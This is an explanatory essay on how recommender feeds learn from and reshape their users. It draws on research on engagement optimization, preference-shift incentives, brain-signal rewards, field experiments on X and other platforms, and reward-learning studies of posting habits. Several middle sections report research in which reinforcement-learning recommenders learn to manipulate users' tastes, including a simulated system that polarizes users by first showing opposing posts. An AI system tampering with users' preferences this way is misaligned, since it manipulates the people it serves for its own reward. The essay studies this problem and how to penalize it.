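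Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan modeled what happens when users' preferences are inconsistent and the platform observes only their behavior. Their model divides the user into two parts, labeled with terms from psychology. In the simplest version, the reflective "system 2" decides whether to start a session, and the impulsive "system 1" determines how long it lasts. The session has a fixed chance of ending after each item. If that chance is one in five, the average session lasts five items.

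Some invented numbers show how this goes wrong. A woman's first video of the evening is worth 1 to her on reflection, each further video is worth 0.1, and each one takes up time worth 0.3. If her sessions average two videos, her net benefit is 1.1 − 0.6 = 0.5. The platform then finds videos that are harder to stop watching, and her sessions grow to four. Engagement has doubled, but her net benefit has dropped to 1.3 − 1.2 = 0.1. If the platform does this again and her sessions grow to five, her net benefit becomes 1.4 − 1.5 = −0.1. At that point she realizes, using system 2, that opening the app isn't worth it, and she deletes it.

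Kleinberg and his colleagues showed that a platform can do this to its users even with good intentions, if it measures their welfare by engagement. Rising engagement isn't always a bad sign in their model. If the platform had found better videos, rather than ones that were harder to stop watching, the woman might have watched more and been glad of it. But session lengths alone can look much the same in both cases. A recommender trained on her longer evening sessions would have served her badly because it had learned her impulses accurately.

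There is some evidence that this happens on X. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which Ziv Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 users about their values, using a psychological scale that runs from humility to hedonism. They then compared each user's "Following" feed, which shows posts from accounts the user chose, with the algorithmic "For You" feed. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. Michael Bernstein, the study's senior author, explains that people sometimes engage with content because it angers them, and that platforms misread this as a desire for more of it.

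A list of someone's values doesn't fully capture what they would want in their feed on reflection, though. Someone who values tradition may also want to know what its critics say. The study would be more informative if the same people had read both feeds and said which posts they were glad to have seen.

### How far ahead a user has to look

Someone who knows that an app learns from her behavior can use that behavior to teach it. Shirali's paper examines how much foresight this takes.

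In one of Shirali's examples, a person opens a music app at work to play calm music. She is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her but keep her listening longer, so playing the singer would better serve the app's goal of maximizing listening. Suppose she listens to 20 songs if the app recommends the singer and 10 if it recommends calm music. While she is working, recommending calm music is worth 10 to her and recommending the singer is worth 8.

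If she accepts the singer less than half the time and always accepts calm music, calm music becomes the better choice for the app, since less than half of 20 is less than 10. But every time she refuses the singer, she gives up 8 right away in return for better recommendations later. Suppose she values each recommendation at a fraction γ of the one before it. Refusing the singer pays off if

γ × value of calm music > value of the singer

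With these numbers, γ has to be above 0.8. Shirali restates this as a horizon, 1 / (1 − γ), which is roughly how many recommendations ahead she has to care about:

horizon > value of calm music / (value of calm music − value of the singer)

Here the horizon is 10 / (10 − 8), or 5. If the singer were worth 9.5 to her instead of 8, it would be 20. The less she loses each time she gives in, the further ahead she has to look, which may be why small lapses are so hard to correct. A user who doesn't look that far ahead accepts whatever she is offered, and the algorithm, in Shirali's words, "effectively aligns her to its own objective."

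The threshold applies when the app's default guess leans heavily toward users who really prefer the singer. The effort one person needs to steer an app therefore depends partly on other users' tastes.

Shirali also found that the app could shorten the required horizon by adding a button that lets her signal her lack of interest. If pressing it takes a little effort, valued at 1, the horizon falls from 5 to 3.5 in the first case and from 20 to 12.5 in the second. The button helps because she no longer has to do all her signaling by giving up songs.

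X's "not interested" option is close to a button of this kind. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed the large weight on negative feedback in the 2023 formula because it let users improve their feeds by spending a little time teaching the algorithm what they didn't want. The option works only as long as the operator gives that feedback enough weight.

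These results are proofs about idealized users, who know exactly what each item is worth to them and face an algorithm that knows their strategies. Real users have to work out both, so their burden is probably heavier. The model also holds the woman's interests fixed for the whole session, so when she gives in, the app determines what she listens to but hasn't trained her to want different things. The results don't show whether an app could also gain by changing what she wants.

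### Brain signals as rewards

A more direct method would train AI on brain signals instead of clicks. When people see a machine make a mistake, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response, called an error-related potential, within a fraction of a second. Electrodes on the scalp can detect it. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this response is appealing as a reward signal because it is automatic and involuntary, so a machine can collect feedback without interrupting anyone.

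In 2015, Iñaki Iturrate and colleagues had volunteers watch three devices, including a real robot arm, try to reach a target. The volunteers only judged each movement as right or wrong, and the devices learned which movements to make from error signals in the volunteers' brain activity. A year later, Thorsten Zander and colleagues used a decoder to guide a cursor across a grid toward a target based on participants' brain responses. The participants thought they were just watching the cursor move.

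The decoders are often only 70% to 80% accurate on single responses, but a learner can still learn a lot from this feedback because the errors partly cancel out. If each response has a 75% chance of being decoded correctly and the errors are independent, a majority vote across five responses will be right about 90% of the time.

Later work tries to get more out of each response. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) objects that earlier systems mostly treated the signal as a yes-or-no alarm, which throws away information about how likely an error was. Many of them also needed fresh calibration for every user. A graded version can add the brain's verdict to an ordinary reward, in its simplest form like this:

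reward = task reward − weight × estimated probability that the person saw an error

Kim (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, tested this general approach on a seven-joint robot arm that had to reach past obstacles. With the best weight on the brain signals, the arm consistently learned faster than with only a sparse reward, which gives it very little to learn from along the way. At some weights, its success rate was also higher. The approach also worked when Kim tested the decoder on people whose recordings it had not been trained on, which suggests that a new user might not need a long calibration.

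Kim chose the best weight after comparing several, so the result may slightly overstate how well the method works. Still, experiments like these, in which a machine adapts its behavior to a brain's reactions, are the closest thing yet to what Musk hoped for.

However, an error-related potential registers only a mismatch between what a person expected and what the machine did. In these experiments, the researchers set the goal that defined a mismatch, and the volunteers had no desire of their own for a robot arm to reach a particular spot. The researchers also decided how much weight to give the brain signal relative to the task reward, much as X decides how much a reply counts.

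### Who supplies the objective

Ordinary clicking meets two of the three conditions for training, since the click depends on what the recommender showed and changes the recommender afterward. It fails the third because most people click to see the video, not to change the recommender. The operator turned clicks into rewards because a recommender that learns from them improves the operator's metric. So the operator trains the recommender, using its customers' reactions.

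A snack company does much the same with a tasting panel. The tasters' reactions determine the results, but the company decides whether to look for the snack people enjoy most or the one they finish fastest.

The comparison with the brain fails here because a feed's operator chooses the objective that users' data trains it to meet. In Musk's picture, the limbic system rewards the cortex directly, and no third party decides which pleasures count. A user who taps "not interested" to improve her feed does train it in the full sense, but only as far as the operator's weighting of that tap allows.

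Feeds can be built to rely on more than clicks. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) introduces MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky that lets users see how it ranks posts and change the ranking themselves. A user can set it up in a calm moment, based on what she thinks she should read. This lets her considered preferences influence the feed in a way that her clicks don't.

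## Why a recommender can gain by changing its user

Shirali's music listener gave in to the singer without growing fonder of her songs. Real listeners often do grow fonder of what they hear, so an app can raise listening time by shifting a person's tastes toward music that keeps them listening longer, as well as by finding more of what they already like. Whether training favors such a shift depends largely on how far into the future it counts rewards.

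### Tastes that move

In the formal version of the problem, the user's tastes are part of the state, meaning everything about the situation that affects what happens next. The recommender follows a policy, a rule that picks an item based on the user's past behavior. Two lines describe each session:

reward now = the user's engagement with the item, given her tastes now

tastes next time = some function of her tastes now and the item she was shown

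A one-step policy picks whichever item brings the highest reward now, so the item's effect on the user's later responses plays no part in its choice. A long-horizon policy maximizes the sum of rewards over many sessions, which depends partly on that effect. The recommender never observes the user's tastes directly and doesn't need any concept of them. It only needs data in which some sequences of items lead to more watching later.

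A hypothetical video app fills each session with one of two items. Item A is a documentary series, which a user watches for 10 minutes every time. Item B is a stream of short clips, which she watches for 6 minutes the first time and one minute longer each time after that, up to 16 minutes.

| Session | Minutes from A | Total from A | Minutes from B | Total from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
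| 5 | 10 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 9 | 10 | 90 | 14 | 90 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 15 | 105 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 16 | 265 |

The one-step policy compares 10 minutes with 6 and shows A every time, which yields 200 minutes over 20 sessions. The long-horizon policy shows B every time and yields 265 minutes. It falls behind in the first four sessions, and its total passes A's only after the ninth. If the policy weights each session at a fraction γ of the one before, showing B gives the higher weighted total over the 20 sessions only when γ is above about 0.83.

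If she had kept watching B for 6 minutes per showing, as she did at first, 20 showings would have produced 120 minutes, far less than A's 200. B's other 145 minutes come from the change in her tastes.

### Changing a user by accident

A one-step policy has no incentive to produce that change, but it can still do so. Most recommenders occasionally show items that don't look like the best choice, to learn about them. If these trials happen to include B five times, the user's response to B rises to 11 minutes. The one-step policy then switches to B and stays with it, so she ends up the same as she would have under the long-horizon policy.

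Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, show how easily this can happen. In their model, tastes and items are both directions in a space of features. The user's affinity for an item runs from −1 to 1, depending on how closely the two directions match. Each showing moves her tastes:

new tastes = old tastes + step size × affinity × item

The model then rescales the result to a fixed length. Her tastes turn toward items she likes and away from items she dislikes. If her affinity for an item starts at 0.6, and the step size starts at 1 and shrinks over time, her affinity rises to 0.83 after one showing, 0.95 after three and 0.99 after nine.

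In such a world, a recommender can easily get high ratings by picking anything the user mildly likes and repeating it until she likes it a lot. Her later high ratings are therefore weak evidence that the recommender found what she originally wanted. Dean and Morgenstern also describe "mode collapse," a loss of variety in which people with different tastes all converge on the nearest available item.

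The recommender can prevent this by mixing items. If it always shows the item closest to her original tastes, her tastes still drift toward that item. For example, if she likes jazz and folk equally, showing only jazz will make her prefer jazz, while a random mix of both can keep her tastes close to where they started. Dean and Morgenstern prove that a suitable mix exists when the catalog has enough variety around her tastes and her sensitivity to each new item declines over time. The recommender also has to work out her original tastes from her reactions to items that are already changing them.

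Their model leaves out boredom and users who cut back. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) includes users who cut back. A user who clicks on everything ends up with an opinion somewhere between her original one and the one the platform promotes. If she gradually reduces her use instead, her opinion drifts back to where it began. That result assumes that her original opinion still influences her, which may be more plausible for political convictions than for a taste in videos.

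### How training uncovers an incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that training a recommender only on immediate rewards can fail to keep it from changing its users, even if no one changes the reward. They call an incentive "hidden" when a behavior would improve a program's performance but the program acts as if it wouldn't.

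Their simplest test of this is a game that a program plays against its own earlier moves. Defecting raises the program's score by half a point in the current round and lowers it by a full point in the next. A program that maximizes only its score for the current round should always defect, and ordinary training produced programs that did. The researchers then trained many copies side by side and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that happened to cooperate had higher scores when they were compared, so cooperation spread, even though each program's own training ignored later rounds.

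The same procedure had a similar effect in a simulated news recommender. Predictions became accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further than under ordinary training. The additional change appeared only with recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that less accurate ones couldn't gain by changing users' interests.

A/B tests that run for weeks can select for influence on users in the same way, even if every version of the feed is a one-step policy. Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating programs among environments, so that none would benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

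A recommender trained to maximize long-term reward has, from the start, an incentive to change its user. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines tampering as "learnable" if changing a user's preferences could raise the recommender's reward. The recommender "exploits" tampering if training would have produced a different policy had recommendations not affected preferences. This second definition is close to the condition that separates training a user from merely influencing them.

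They tested the idea on simulated users who each received 30 political posts from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. One user on the moderate left initially had a 30% chance of clicking a left-wing post, 25% for a centrist one and 10% for a right-wing one. Under a rule loosely based on polarization research, seeing posts from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on their own side's posts.

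A Q-learning program spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence identifying a user's politics. It then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing posts, although they seldom clicked on them. In the second half, it switched to left-wing posts, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist user was not susceptible to this, and the program served that user's existing tastes.

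A simple policy that chose at random for the first third of the time and then stuck with the most successful source earned about as much. An operator might therefore lose little by ruling out tampering, but repeated training runs still led to the tampering policy. The researchers built the weakness into their simulated users, so the experiment shows how a learning system responds to such a weakness but doesn't measure how common it is among real people.

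### Putting a price on the shift

To avoid this, an operator must first predict how a new policy would change its users. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes learning to predict this from past records of what users saw and chose. The researchers trained a transformer to estimate a user's next preferences from their history. They assumed a formula for converting those preferences into a probability for each available choice, and trained the network to fit the choices users had made. They could then simulate a user under an untried policy by repeatedly generating a choice and adding it to the history.

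The next step is to decide which changes are acceptable. The researchers define "safe shifts," changes that they trust not to be especially harmful, and treat large departures from them as suspect. One version takes the user's initial preferences as the baseline. Another uses the preferences she would have developed with a recommender that picked items at random, as a rough stand-in for having no recommender at all. The distance from a baseline is

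shift = engagement under the tastes the policy produced − engagement the same items would get under the baseline tastes

The researchers tested the method on simulated users, because nobody can check the estimates against a real person's true preferences. The users gradually adopted tastes that suited what they expected to see. Users with certain tastes made more predictable choices, which made them more profitable. The reinforcement-learning policy concentrated the whole group in one small range of tastes. The one-step policy pushed them the same way, but less strongly.

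To score a policy, the researchers added up its engagement under the users' current tastes, their initial tastes and the tastes they would have had with random recommendations:

| Policy | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Random-feed tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Reinforcement learning with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

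On this measure, the unpenalized reinforcement-learning policy was 35% worse than the one-step policy, which was 40% worse than the penalized one. The comparison between the two unpenalized policies is more informative, since neither was trained on the full sum. The penalized policy was trained on that sum, so its high score mainly shows that the training worked. It got about 30% less engagement than the unpenalized reinforcement-learning policy and about 8% less than the one-step policy, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight.

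The results held up reasonably well when the researchers trained policies on the learned model of users instead of the true one. The penalized policy's true score was 15.52 and the unpenalized policy's was 3.36. The learned model ranked the two correctly, but it estimated the unpenalized policy's score at 7.17, more than twice the true value, and so greatly understated its harm.

In the example with A and B, a penalty can reverse the long-horizon policy's choice. With the user's original tastes as the baseline, B's shift is 265 − 120 = 145 minutes, and A's is zero. If the operator subtracts some weight times the shift, the scores are

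A: 200

B: 265 − weight × 145

A becomes the better choice once the weight exceeds 65 / 145, or about 0.45. The operator then gives up 65 minutes of viewing over 20 sessions to leave her tastes alone.

### When the change is growth

B could just as well have been a language course. A beginner might manage only six minutes, then happily spend 16 once she can follow a conversation. The figures would be the same, and the penalty would still keep her on documentaries. People acquire many of their most valued interests this way, so a recommender that held everyone to their original tastes would be a poor guide to music, books or anything else that takes practice to enjoy.

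Changing the baseline helps, but it also changes the result. Suppose that without personalization the app would have alternated between A and B, starting with A. She would have developed some taste for B anyway, and under those tastes, 20 showings of B would be worth 210 minutes instead of 120. B's shift is now only 55 minutes, and A wins only if the weight exceeds about 1.18. An operator that wanted to keep showing B could do so by choosing the second baseline.

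Neither baseline is neutral, because an earlier feed may have shaped the user's original tastes, and few people would choose to have their interests formed by random videos. Researchers can't measure how a person's tastes would develop if she could see everything available and had full control over the process, so Carroll and colleagues treat the random feed as a practical substitute. They also acknowledge that penalties like theirs will sometimes flag harmless changes as suspect.

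Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that if a recommender works from a fixed model of someone's tastes and she becomes interested in politics on her own, it will keep showing her too little politics. Krueger and colleagues often prefer removing the recommender's incentive to change people to giving it an incentive to keep them the same, because people should remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments.

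Another option is to limit the size of the change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes one cap on how far a system may move a person's preferences relative to a reference policy and another on how fast. If the cap in the example were four minutes, the recommender could show B only four times. Those sessions would bring in 30 minutes of viewing, compared with 40 for A, so a recommender that maximized viewing would show A instead. But the cap would also stop the language course.

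Longer planning horizons can also help users. PsyPost's *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* describes a theoretical model in which recommenders showed good items so often that people grew sick of them. Even an algorithm that correctly assumed tastes would change offered too little variety, because it didn't plan far enough ahead to account for the benefit of helping someone appreciate a new genre. A policy that plans only one step ahead is safer against deliberate manipulation, but it wouldn't help users develop new tastes.

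So the size of a preference shift doesn't show whether it was good for the person. The clips and the language course differ in how they fit her considered preferences, including whether she would have agreed to the change beforehand and whether she is glad of it afterward. People who have come to like something tend to approve of liking it, so asking only afterward would favor the recommender. Asking beforehand is biased against the change, since a beginner can't fully know what fluency is worth.

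### Long-horizon training in industry

Large platforms train recommenders on delayed rewards. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a system at Pinterest that learns from what users do later as well as from their immediate response. Pinterest tested it on 1.5% of its home-feed traffic for three to four weeks. The company tracked time spent and the number of daily, weekly and monthly active users, and reported statistically significant gains.

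Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, used reinforcement learning to maximize the long-term value of the relationship between each viewer and each creator. When it applied the method to 20% of the users of its short-video feed in late 2024, average watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%, according to *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025). The paper calls even a 0.02% gain in retention highly significant at Kuaishou's scale.

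The closest real-world counterpart to the contest between A and B is *RecoMind* (2025), which compared a reinforcement-learning policy with a one-step policy in a live test on 40 million users of a video platform. The reinforcement-learning policy increased the number of videos watched by 8.85% and "long watches" by 15.81%, although a watch counted as long after just 10 seconds. However, the policy was optimized only for the current session. Users' tastes probably don't change much in that time, so a better order of videos may explain most of the gain.

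It isn't clear from these figures how the systems kept people watching. A policy may retain users by preventing boredom, introducing them to creators they like or making them want something new. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes this point about an earlier video recommender, whose watch time rose by 0.85% after one improvement to the training method. The system's designers had assumed that recommendations change users over time, but they never isolated that effect, and the gains they demonstrated came from showing a different range of videos.

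The incentive is therefore present in systems that millions of people use, and operators have the means to act on it. It is still unknown whether their recommenders exploit it, in Kasirzadeh and Evans's sense. Higher retention alone can't show whether they do, but an operator could learn more by giving one group of users a long-horizon feed and another a one-step feed for several months, then showing both groups the same mix of items and comparing what they choose.

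### What field experiments have found

Outside researchers have mostly tested whether feeds change political opinions, which is easier to measure. The effects they have found are small, and several experiments found none.

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports an experiment on real people that came close to Carroll's random baseline. An Indian platform similar to TikTok replaced the personalized feeds of 2 million randomly chosen users with random posts, while 6 million others kept the usual algorithm. Over a month, the users with random feeds spent 35% less time on the platform and saw 27% fewer "toxic" posts, mostly attacks on India's Muslim minority. But they were 18% more likely to share such a post when they saw one. A survey afterward found no difference in political attitudes and was precise enough to rule out changes of five percentage points or more.

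Kalra concludes that users' behavior is largely "immalleable" and estimates that a 1% cut in exposure to toxic posts reduces sharing by only 0.16%. That estimate comes from a model in which tastes in content are fixed, so it isn't independent evidence that they are fixed. A month of random posts may also be too short to undo tastes that years of personalized posts helped form.

An experiment on X suggests that a feed algorithm can change its users' political views. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, while switching the other way had no detectable effect. Neither switch affected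 party identification or affective polarization, which is the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other one.

The algorithm had led some people to follow conservative activists. The researchers found that the chronological feeds of newly exposed users would contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. The algorithm therefore still affects what people see after it is switched off, through the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues think this helps explain why earlier experiments that switched off the algorithms on Facebook and Instagram found no political effects.

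The finding about switching the algorithm on comes from about 1,200 people who had chosen the chronological feed, and they may have differed from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The researchers also didn't switch the algorithm on and then off again for the same people. The lasting change may be more in the accounts a person follows than in the person, though the two may be hard to separate for someone who reads X every day.

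Redesigning a feed can also change how its users feel. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 American election. Five alternative rankings promoted material such as reliable news or posts likely to appeal to both parties. Together they narrowed the gap in feelings toward the two parties by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale. That is a small change, but it equals about two and a half years of growth in the gap, which had been widening by an average of 0.6 degrees a year.

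The same rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. They reduced daily use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes and Reddit by 0.2 minutes, and increased daily use of X by 0.32 minutes. The extension worked only on desktop computers. People could still see the ordinary feeds on their phones, which probably weakened the effects.

*Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a site that imitated YouTube. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarizing effect in the short term.

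These results count against the idea that feeds can quickly remake anyone's politics. They are weaker evidence about changes like the one in the example with A and B, because people probably change their party less readily than their taste in videos. Average opinions can also hide changes in opposite directions, like those in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, where left-wing users moved left and right-wing users moved right. An operator also doesn't need large effects. A survey of a few thousand people would almost certainly miss a change in habits that raised retention by 0.02%, but a company that tests its feeds on millions of users can detect it and keep the version that caused it.

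## What feeds and notifications do to reward learning and the brain

An app could shape a person's reward circuitry in at least three ways. It could activate the circuitry, as the smell of fresh bread does when someone passes a bakery. It could teach the circuitry, as good bread does when the person comes to expect more from that bakery and starts taking that street to work. Or it could alter how strongly the circuitry responds to rewards of every kind, or how fast it learns from them. In the prediction-error rule, teaching changes the expectation, while alteration would change the learning rate or the size of the reward signal.

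Apps activate reward circuitry, as does almost anything people like. There is fairly strong evidence that they also train it, at least in people who post, but only weak evidence that they alter it. Public debate tends to focus on alteration, perhaps because it sounds the most alarming, but an operator doesn't need to alter a brain to train it, because healthy brains learn from rewards.

### Scans of people watching feeds

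Most brain studies of social media rely on functional MRI, which tracks blood flow as a rough sign of how active a region is. *A Systematic Review of Structural and Functional MRI Studies* (Wadsley and Ihssen, 2023) covers 28 MRI studies of social media use, 13 of which scanned people while they did a task. In one of these, 30 people watched clips that TikTok had picked for them and clips that it hadn't. The personalized clips produced more activity in the ventral tegmental area, a part of the midbrain with many dopamine neurons, and in regions that are active when people think about themselves.

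Likes have a similar effect. When 32 teenagers saw their own photos in a simulated Instagram feed, the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, was more active for photos that seemed to have many likes. In another experiment that Wadsley and Ihssen review, this region's response to praise, but not to money, predicted how intensely people used Facebook.

High activity in the ventral tegmental area does not by itself show that the viewers felt pleasure or were becoming addicted. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Research Insights on 'Problematic Use of Short Video'*, argue from this activity to pleasure, then to weaker self-control and finally to craving. In 2006 the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack described the problem with such arguments, which he called reverse inference. Suppose a region is active in 80% of experiments in which people feel pleasure and in 40% of those in which they don't.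 Out of 50 experiments of each kind, it will be active in 40 with pleasure and 20 without, so seeing it active raises the chance of pleasure only from 50% to 67%. The ventral tegmental area also responds to surprise and to cues, and on the standard account its dopamine neurons signal a prediction error, not pleasure. Favorite music also releases dopamine in the striatum, so dopamine release alone does not show addiction.

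In animals, researchers can test whether a circuit drives behavior by switching it on. In *Medial prefrontal cortex and anteromedial thalamus interaction regulates goal-directed behavior* (2022), Yang, Hu and colleagues let mice press a lever to stimulate neurons at the front of their own brains. Half of the mice pressed at least once every 1.5 seconds for half an hour. Stimulating the pathways between this area and part of the thalamus also activated dopamine neurons, and the mice pressed less when the researchers inhibited those neurons. The paper also reports a small proof-of-concept scan in which the same two regions were active together in people watching engaging video clips. Only the mouse experiments show that this circuit can drive behavior, since the scan just measured activity while people watched.

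ThePrint's *What happens in the brain when you’re scrolling?* describes a newer experiment in which 56 young adults had less activity in regions involved in cognitive control while they freely watched short videos. The videos could weaken self-control, but people absorbed in anything enjoyable may also have little need for self-control. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to test the viewers' self-control afterward and compare it with that of people who had spent the same time watching a good film.

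### Likes and the pace of posting

Behavior is better evidence than brain scans that feeds teach their users. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, analyzed over a million posts by 4,168 people. About half used Instagram, and the rest posted pictures on forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. They applied a theory of how fast a rat presses a lever for food, treating posts as lever presses and likes as food.

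In this theory, there are two costs to balance. Posting in quick succession takes effort, and waiting means missing the likes that another post would have brought. A simplified version is

cost = effort / gap + average rate of likes × gap

where the gap is the time between posts. Suppose the effort is 4 and the average rate of likes is 1 a day. A gap of one day costs 4 + 1 = 5, a gap of four days costs 1 + 4 = 5, and a gap of two days costs 2 + 2 = 4, which is the lowest possible. If the rate of likes rises to 4 a day, the best gap falls to one day. Someone who gets more likes should therefore post sooner. In the full model, users don't calculate any of this. They learn the average rate through prediction errors and adjust their pace after every post.

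The model fitted about 70% of the Instagram users better than a model in which each person posts at a steady average pace. When a user's estimated rate of likes was high, they waited about 18% less time before posting again than when the rate was low, a difference of roughly eight hours. On the forums, the wait was 8% to 18% shorter. Some users hardly responded to likes.

A model that assumes a steady pace is easy to beat, though, and something else, such as a holiday, may increase both posting and likes. Lindström and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted for 25 minutes. The likes appeared to come from other participants, but the researchers set the numbers. People waited 10.9% longer between posts when each post got 0 to 9 likes than when it got 10 to 19. So likes can change the pace of posting, but 25 minutes is too short to tell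 whether the change lasts.

### When posting becomes a habit

People may keep posting even after they stop caring much about likes. Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) tested for this in 2,696 Twitter users in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*. They compared seven models of what determines the time between posts, including a fixed pace, a gradual drift, pure reward learning and pure habit. In the habit model, people repeat their recent pace regardless of the likes they get.

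The researchers developed the analysis on 1,138 users, registered their plan, and then repeated the analysis on the other 1,558. In both groups, a mixture of reward learning and habit fitted best, and better than Lindström's model. After a post that got more likes than usual, the next one tended to come sooner. Simulated users without reward learning didn't show this pattern, so habit alone can't explain the data.

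Frequent posters relied more on habit. The link is statistically clear but weak, since habit strength accounts for only about 1% of the variation in how often people post. Younger people and women adjusted more to likes, while older people and men relied more on habit. Turner and colleagues found no relationship between any of these measures and well-being.

"Habit" also has a narrow meaning here. A sports reporter who tweets after every match would look habitual, even though she has good reasons for the schedule. Both studies cover posting, while many people mostly scroll. Turner and colleagues suggest that their model could be used for scrolling too, but that would require a record of which items a viewer found rewarding, and there is no equivalent of a like count for a viewer's enjoyment.

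### Who controls the likes

Likes come from other people, but a feed's operator affects how many a user gets by deciding how many people see each post. Suppose a feed shows a woman's photo to 200 people and 5% of them like it, so she gets 10 likes. It shows her next photo to 1,000 people and 3% like it, so she gets 30. Her reward has tripled, although a smaller share of viewers liked the second photo. If she now posts more photos similar to the second, she is learning mainly from the operator's decision to show that photo to more people.

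Neither study can separate these influences, because neither recorded how many people saw each post. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm may give frequent posters more visibility, in which case posting quickly would itself bring likes. The share of the learning that comes from the platform's optimization is therefore unknown. That share was probably smaller in the gardening forum, where people posted in shared threads, than in a feed that ranks every post.

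An operator can adjust social rewards without faking any. In a Facebook experiment published in 2016, Dean Eckles, René Kizilcec and Eytan Bakshy varied how strongly the site encouraged people to comment on their friends' posts. People whose friends saw the stronger encouragement got more feedback, which led them to post more and to comment more on other people's posts. Their friends wrote the comments themselves, but would not have written some of them without the stronger encouragement. If an operator keeps such a design because it makes people post more, it is training them in the full sense.

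### How interface features reinforce use

Feeds reward people unpredictably. Most posts are dull, a few are wonderful, and the next swipe could bring either. B. F. Skinner and Charles Ferster found in the 1950s that pigeons peck fast and steadily when food comes after an unpredictable number of pecks. Animals trained this way keep responding long after the food stops. Interest probably lasts because unpredictable rewards keep producing prediction errors. But email and fishing are unpredictable too, so unpredictability alone doesn't show that an operator is training anyone.

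Endless scroll removes the places where a person would naturally stop. If the end of a page gives people a moment to reconsider, removing it might cut the chance of stopping after each item from one in five to one in ten. In the model by Kleinberg and his colleagues, that would double the average session from five items to ten, even if the items were no better.

Autoplay makes continuing the default, so at first it is more like a nudge than a reward. Brennan Schaffner and colleagues tested it with 76 American Netflix users and found that those who turned autoplay off had shorter sessions and watched less per day. The experiment didn't test whether months of autoplay also make people more inclined to keep watching when it is off.

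A notification is a learned cue. After some buzzes have brought messages from friends, a new buzz can make a person pick up the phone, even if it turns out to be for an advertisement. In a 2019 experiment, Nicholas Fitz and colleagues randomly assigned 237 people in India to different notification schedules for two weeks. Those who got their notifications in three batches a day felt more attentive and more in control of their phones than those who got them as usual. Those who got none felt more anxious and more afraid of missing something.

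Maxi Heitmayer and Saadi Lahlou had 37 people wear small cameras and found that 89% of the times they used their phones, no notification had prompted them. Most checking seems to start with the person, or with some cue in the day such as waiting for a bus. Notifications may have helped to build the habit, but switching them off won't necessarily end it.

Streaks, the counters that show how many days in a row someone has used an app, give users something to lose by skipping a day. A language learner may face the same lesson on day 200 as on day 2, but she would lose a much longer streak by skipping it. Jackie Silverman and Alixandra Barasch found that people were less likely to continue an activity when an app drew attention to a broken streak than when it showed an intact one. The counter can therefore also reduce use after a streak breaks, which may be why many apps sell or give away streak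 repairs.

Researchers have studied features like these less than they have studied users. Zhan and Zhu's *Influencing factors of short-form video addiction among Chinese university students* (2025) covers 28 studies of Chinese students, and only three looked at anything about the platform. The rest mostly related heavy use to loneliness, personality or family background.

### Paying people to use their phones less

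In "Digital Addiction" (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested whether heavy use simply means that people like their apps. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that tracked their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

For three weeks, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group about $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. The group used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the others. After the payments stopped, they still used them 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks and 12 minutes a day less over the three weeks after that. The reduction outlasted the payments, which is good evidence that use is habit-forming. The shrinking difference also suggests that the old habit partly came back.

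Another group got no payment, only a tool for setting their own daily time limits. People who always did what they preferred wouldn't need such a tool, but this group cut their time on the apps by about 22 minutes a day, or 16%. The researchers combined both results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. The estimate is higher than 16% partly because people could override their limits and didn't fully foresee their lapses.

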